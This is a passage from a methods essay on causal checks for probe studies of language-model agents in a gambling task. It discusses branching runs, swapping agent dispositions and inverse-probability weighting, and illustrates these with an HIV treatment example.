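Random events that occur after the probe reading offer a further check on the analysis. Sopasakis and Sopasakis (2026), in *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation*, propose this check for recordings of brain activity and have so far tried it only on synthetic data. The experimenter fixes the measurement and then draws a random delay, which the measurement should not predict. A slot machine provides such a draw at every round. If a probe reading taken before a spin predicts whether the spin wins, information from after the reading has leaked into the analysis.

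### Branching from one state

Another option is to copy a run at some step and let the agent continue from there many times, as Bulut did with reasoning traces. All the continuations share one probe score, and the proportion that fail estimates the chance of failure given their history. With m continuations and a true chance of q, the standard error is

√(q(1 − q) / m)

For q = 0.5 it is 0.25 with four continuations and 0.125 with 16.

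To test whether a probe's score carries information beyond the balance, the researcher would branch from pairs of histories that have equal balances but different scores. If the histories with higher scores also fail more often, the score does carry extra information. Averaging outcomes over the branches removes most of the luck, which ordinary matching does not do. However, the test still requires that such pairs exist, and it does not show whether the extra information was visible elsewhere in the log.

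The method assumes that the researcher can restore the environment exactly, including files, web pages and accounts. It also needs equal remaining budgets, and Bulut's restart comparisons show why. Researchers have already used parts of the method with probes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed repeated runs, which are branches from the start of a task. Subhnil and colleagues trained their value probe on branches from partway through a trace, but did not pair steps with equal visible states.

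A researcher can also give the same log to two different agents. Suppose a bold player and a cautious player each take over a game with $50 left. The bold player has a 70% chance of going bankrupt in the next round, and the cautious player has no chance. Because both start with the same balance, the comparison measures the effect of the disposition from that point on. For this to work, the researcher must be able to switch the disposition, for example through the instructions, and the agent must not simply imitate the bets in the log. Imitation is a real possibility, since Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when the history already contained some.

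### Weighting runs by the chance of each choice

When nobody can rerun the task, researchers can apply inverse-probability weighting to the existing records. This method weights each patient or run by 1 divided by the probability of the choices made, given the state at the time. The weights in the imaginary HIV study are as follows.

| Treatment | CD4 count | Patients | Probability of that treatment | Weight | Weighted number |
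|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither month | high | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 3.33 | 8,000 |
| Neither month | low | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 24,000 |
| Both months | high | 3,200 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 5 | 16,000 |
| Both months | low | 6,400 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 16,000 |

With these numbers, the average health score is 60 for both courses of treatment, which is correct. The weighting removes the count's influence on who gets the drug but keeps the drug's effect on the count.

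The correction can be large in real data. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 men with HIV. Men taking zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced this ratio to 2.3. Also weighting for later changes in health reduced it to 0.7 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug probably reduced deaths.

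The method needs overlap, a correct model of the choice probabilities, and a record of everything that influenced both the choices and the outcome. Very unlikely choices produce enormous weights, so a few cases can dominate the result. To limit this, analysts use stabilised weights, which *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) writes out for two steps:

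SW = P(A₀) / P(A₀ | L₀) × P(A₁ | A₀) / P(A₁ | A₀, L₀, L₁)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the choices and L₀ and L₁ the states before them.

In one respect, this method suits language-model agents better than patients. The model computes the probability of each token from the text it has received, so a researcher with access to the model can record the probabilities instead of estimating them. Nothing outside that text can have influenced the choice, so unmeasured confounders are not a concern as long as the method's weights use the full history. If the agent reasons before it acts, the calculation is harder, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same action and the researcher has to sample them.

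Overlap is more likely to fail. If an agent stakes $50 at a given point only once in a hundred times, that choice gets a weight of 100 before any stabilising, and the weights multiply over the steps. The bold players in the first example always stake $50, so weighting can't estimate how they would have fared with a smaller bet.

Weighting also estimates how a pattern of bets affects bankruptcy, which most probe studies do not try to measure. It cannot be applied to a hidden state, because a hidden state is not a choice and has probability 1 given the full history, so there is no alternative to weight it against. A researcher could train and score a probe on weighted runs, but the balance in those runs would still depend on the bets, and the probe could still infer one from the other. Ruan, Esfandyaridoulabi, Bulut, Subhnil and their colleagues used first steps, matching and regression instead.
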